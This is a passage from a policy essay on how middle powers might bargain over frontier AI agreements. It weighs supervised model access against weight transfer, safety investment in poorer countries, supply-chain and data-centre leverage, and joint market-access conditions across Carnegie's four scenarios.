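Offering states technology to persuade them to join an agreement can spread the capability the agreement is meant to control. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. With AI, the risk depends largely on whether the recipient gets an account to use a model or a copy of its weights.

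| | Supervised access | Transfer of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Who can end the use | The developer or its home government | Only the recipient |
| What the developer can see | Requests and answers | Nothing, unless the recipient agrees |
| Where secret government data goes | Usually to the developer's servers | It can stay in the country |
| How the capability can spread | Distillation and stolen accounts | Theft, copying and removal of safeguards |

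Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic shared Mythos, gave its partners supervised access. But after the United States lifted its controls on Mythos and Fable, the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* reports that more and more countries want control over how AI is built, used and governed within their borders. These countries will value access less if Washington can withdraw it at short notice, so persuading them to join will take a bigger offer.

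A contract could make supervised access more dependable. The developer might promise six months' notice before withdrawing a model, unless the user is caught misusing it. That would give a health ministry time to move to another model. But a company can't promise that its own government won't overrule the contract, so that government would have to sign as well.

If a leading state transfers a model's weights 12 months after release, the transfer would add little danger, but the recipient would also gain little. Open-weight models lag by two to ten months, so one of similar general ability is probably available by then. Weights valuable enough to change a government's decision are usually ones that others would also like to steal. Supervised access is therefore the better reward at the frontier, and open-weight models are a useful backup if that access ends.

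### Does safety hold back poorer countries?

Many governments believe safety rules slow growth, which makes C and F look large. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue in a Brookings Institution article, *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, that safety can instead support innovation. "Global Majority" is their term for most of the world outside the rich West. They say safety spending prevents losses, makes technology fit local conditions, and builds the trust that customers and investors need.

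The 2022 ransomware attack reportedly cost Costa Rica about 2.4 per cent of its annual GDP, or roughly $1.6 billion, more than sixty times the American aid it later received. A modest security budget that stopped the attack would have been worthwhile even if this estimate is several times too high. But Costa Rica would have had this reason to spend without any treaty, and the loss is a much stronger argument for investing in cyber defence than for inspecting data centres for the benefit of other countries.

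To show why local conditions matter, they cite the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never produced power. They blame a failure to consider local risks such as environmental hazards and a shortage of engineers. Politics also contributed. The government that abandoned the plant in 1986 had just replaced the Marcos dictatorship, and the Chernobyl disaster happened that April. The example still shows that it can be expensive to consider safety only after construction.

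M-PESA, Kenya's mobile payment service, has been cited as an example of trust, with its success credited to strong security and institutional backing. Customers' money sat in bank accounts held in trust, which gave people good reason to use the service. But the central bank let M-PESA start in 2007 without a full set of rules, and detailed regulations on mobile payments came only years later. The case supports a few well-chosen protections early on, but it could equally be used to argue against heavy regulation.

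Wiaterek and colleagues make a good case that adopting some safety measures is in a state's own interest. Their examples don't cover duties that mostly benefit other countries, such as refusing a profitable data-centre customer or reporting an embarrassing incident. For those duties, a government needs outside aid or the threat of a penalty.

### What non-leading states can bargain with

Some states can ask for better terms because others need what they have. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, wafers, memory chips and other equipment that American AI depends on. An unattributed Chatham House chapter on sovereign AI suggests that middle powers deliberately specialise in one part of the supply chain until others can't do without them.

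Brookings advises against using these positions as a threat. The US could respond by attaching conditions to chip licences, tightening cloud contracts or using defence relationships to discourage the group. Japan would be vulnerable because Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. A Dutch ban on lithography exports would also eventually reduce the supply of chips to Dutch companies. The threat is most credible when several suppliers make it together and when it is limited, for example to a delay in servicing machines.

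Economic leverage may also fail because the other side doesn't weigh economic costs in the expected way. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that no economic interdependence truly binds the current American administration. Some evidence suggests that this claim is too strong. According to Hindustan Times' *How to survive a predatory world order*, President Trump threatened Denmark over Greenland but dropped the idea of ownership after financial markets fell sharply and European states prepared trade measures. The fall in the markets may have influenced him more than the European measures, but the markets were also reacting to economic costs.

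Hosting data centres gives states a different kind of influence. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of an interview, recommends contracts with AI companies instead of treaties with Washington. A company that has spent billions on a site in Norway would lobby against any order that cut Norway off. The host country could also make inspections and incident reports a condition of the building permit, which is much easier before construction than after.

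Countries can give up too much to host data centres. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, opposes proposals for Europe to offer permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in exchange for access to American models, because she thinks they would deepen its dependence. A subsidised data centre gives the host influence only if the contract guarantees something in return. Hosts also face a physical risk. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the conflict that began in February 2026.

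### Joint conditions on market access

In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union act together as buyers. These countries would let developers sell in their combined markets only if the developers accepted pre-release testing and independent audits. The governments would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), which summarises their article, says LaForge and Orr want a common agenda ready for the Geneva AI summit in June 2027.

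A joint market matters because a test costs a developer about the same however many customers it gives access to. A developer will pay $20 million for a set of audits to keep $2 billion in annual profit, but will leave a market worth $2 million. It might ignore a rule set by Kenya alone, but would not ignore one shared by Kenya and the European Union. Developers lose the saving if each country demands a slightly different test, and Schwab and colleagues found that the wording in use today is far from uniform.

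Governments could begin with rules for their own purchases. According to Brookings, public authorities in the European Union spend roughly €2 trillion a year on goods, works and services, about 13.6 per cent of the Union's GDP. Only a small part of that goes on AI, but developers would not want to lose hospitals, power grids and railways as customers. A purchasing rule can also be quicker to adopt than a law covering every private sale.

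The group would be hard to hold together. Any member could attract business by dropping the conditions while the others kept them. Carnegie Endowment's *The Middle Power Moment* (2026) expects shifting groups of states to form around particular issues, because middle powers differ too much in interests and values to present a united front. The United States would also press members. ECFR's *Capability club* says it has already used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain.

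There are a few signs of progress. According to PYMNTS, more than 30 leaders have endorsed a call for coordination and an international AI agency. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Britain is considering a law to require reports of serious AI incidents. Neither step places conditions on market access yet.

Conditions on market access have little influence on developers who give their models away, so LaForge and Orr's proposal would improve testing most for closed models and for open-weight models whose developers also sell a service in those markets.

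### Switching suppliers and acting as referee

A buyer has more influence if it has an alternative. *Digital swing states*, an opinion article in Hindustan Times, recommends that middle powers prepare to move to open-weight models if the United States restricts access or chips. This threat is easy to make, but its strength depends on how good those models are.

Competition between suppliers can also undermine safety conditions. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht compares AI with China's Belt and Road loans, which some countries accepted because Western terms were too demanding. He expects China to offer ready-built AI infrastructure to countries that failed to secure their own. In the worked example, $6 million of the aid was access to models. If Beijing offered equivalent access without inspections, the country would no longer need to join to get it, and joining would leave it $3 million worse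 off than staying out.

A few states could also offer to check what the leading states can't check for themselves. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), which studies South Korea, Singapore and India, argues that when great powers can't verify each other's claims about AI, capable states in between can certify and mediate. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* also describes a role for middle powers as neutral parties in verification. Singapore could perhaps host inspectors whom both Washington and Beijing trust, but both governments would first have to agree to give inspectors access.

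Sierra Leone has none of these advantages. Its influence comes from what others need from it, such as police who will arrest an attacker or officials who will report an incident. This cooperation may be worth paying for, but it will rarely give Sierra Leone enough influence to change the terms of an agreement. Small states would do better to negotiate as a group, for instance through the African Union.

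### Carnegie's four scenarios

Which of these levers works depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his Carnegie colleagues Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil sort possible futures by the speed of progress at the frontier and by the "frontier premium", their term for the gap in ability between the leading models and cheap or freely available ones. The four resulting scenarios are Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

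In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Huge amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, developers block distillation and protect their methods, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. The United States then has the means and the motive to restrict the best models. Going by their names, Tiered Access fits slow progress with a large gap, Transform or Die fast progress with a small gap, and Adopt for Advantage slow progress with a small gap.

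The ratings below are inferences from how each lever works. The last row covers something leading states can offer, which determines how much they can ask for in return.

| | Slow progress, small gap | Fast progress, small gap | Slow progress, large gap | Fast progress, large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain positions | Some value | Some value | High | Highest |
| Data-centre sites | Low | Some value | Some value | High |
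| Joint market conditions | High | Some value | Some value | Low |
| Threat to switch models | High | High | Low | Low |
| Model access as a reward | Low | Low | High | Highest |

Winter-Levy and colleagues think supply-chain chokepoints would be useful to middle powers in almost every future, and most useful where AI most threatens their economic and political standing. Even a state with a large lead needs machines and memory chips from abroad. Slower progress gives it more time to find other suppliers, so the chokepoints lose some of their value. Data-centre sites matter most when developers need computing power faster than they can build it at home.

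Governments need time to set joint market conditions, because they have to agree on a test and pass laws. They also need a tolerable alternative if they are to refuse untested closed models. An open-weight model can fill that role if it is nearly as capable. If it is far behind, sellers know that a refusal may hurt the buyer's hospitals and companies more than it hurts the seller.

Economic ties may also matter less as military uses of AI grow. Leicht, in *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, considers economic incentives sufficient while AI remains mainly civilian, but thinks middle powers will need strategic leverage if security uses grow. That shift is most likely if leading models are far ahead of those anyone can download, because a leading state has little reason to guard an ability that is freely available.

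Experts disagree about how the gap will change. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* warns that it could widen if training keeps requiring huge resources and models begin to improve themselves. The Tony Blair Institute argues that most of AI's value will come from adapting and using models, so countries can do well without building the best ones. Current evidence doesn't fully support either view, since open-weight models are only months behind on general tests but did much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws. A country might therefore face a small gap in office work and a large one in cyber defence.

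*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that signatories' incentives may be sensitive to how far the leading state is ahead of the next. A government may want to renegotiate if that gap grows or shrinks after it signs, so an agreement would need regular reviews of what each side gives.

Dangerous abilities spread soonest in the small-gap scenarios, so this is where the leading states most need other governments to report incidents and arrest attackers. But access to a closed model is also worth least as a reward in these scenarios. In the worked example, if good open-weight models cut the value of the promised access from $6 million a year to $1 million, the country's total gains would fall from $21 million to $16 million. Its costs would still be $18 million, so it would stay out. To persuade it to join, the other members would have to add more than $2 million in benefits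 that an open-weight model can't replace, such as emergency help after a cyberattack or a share of a vaccine stockpile.
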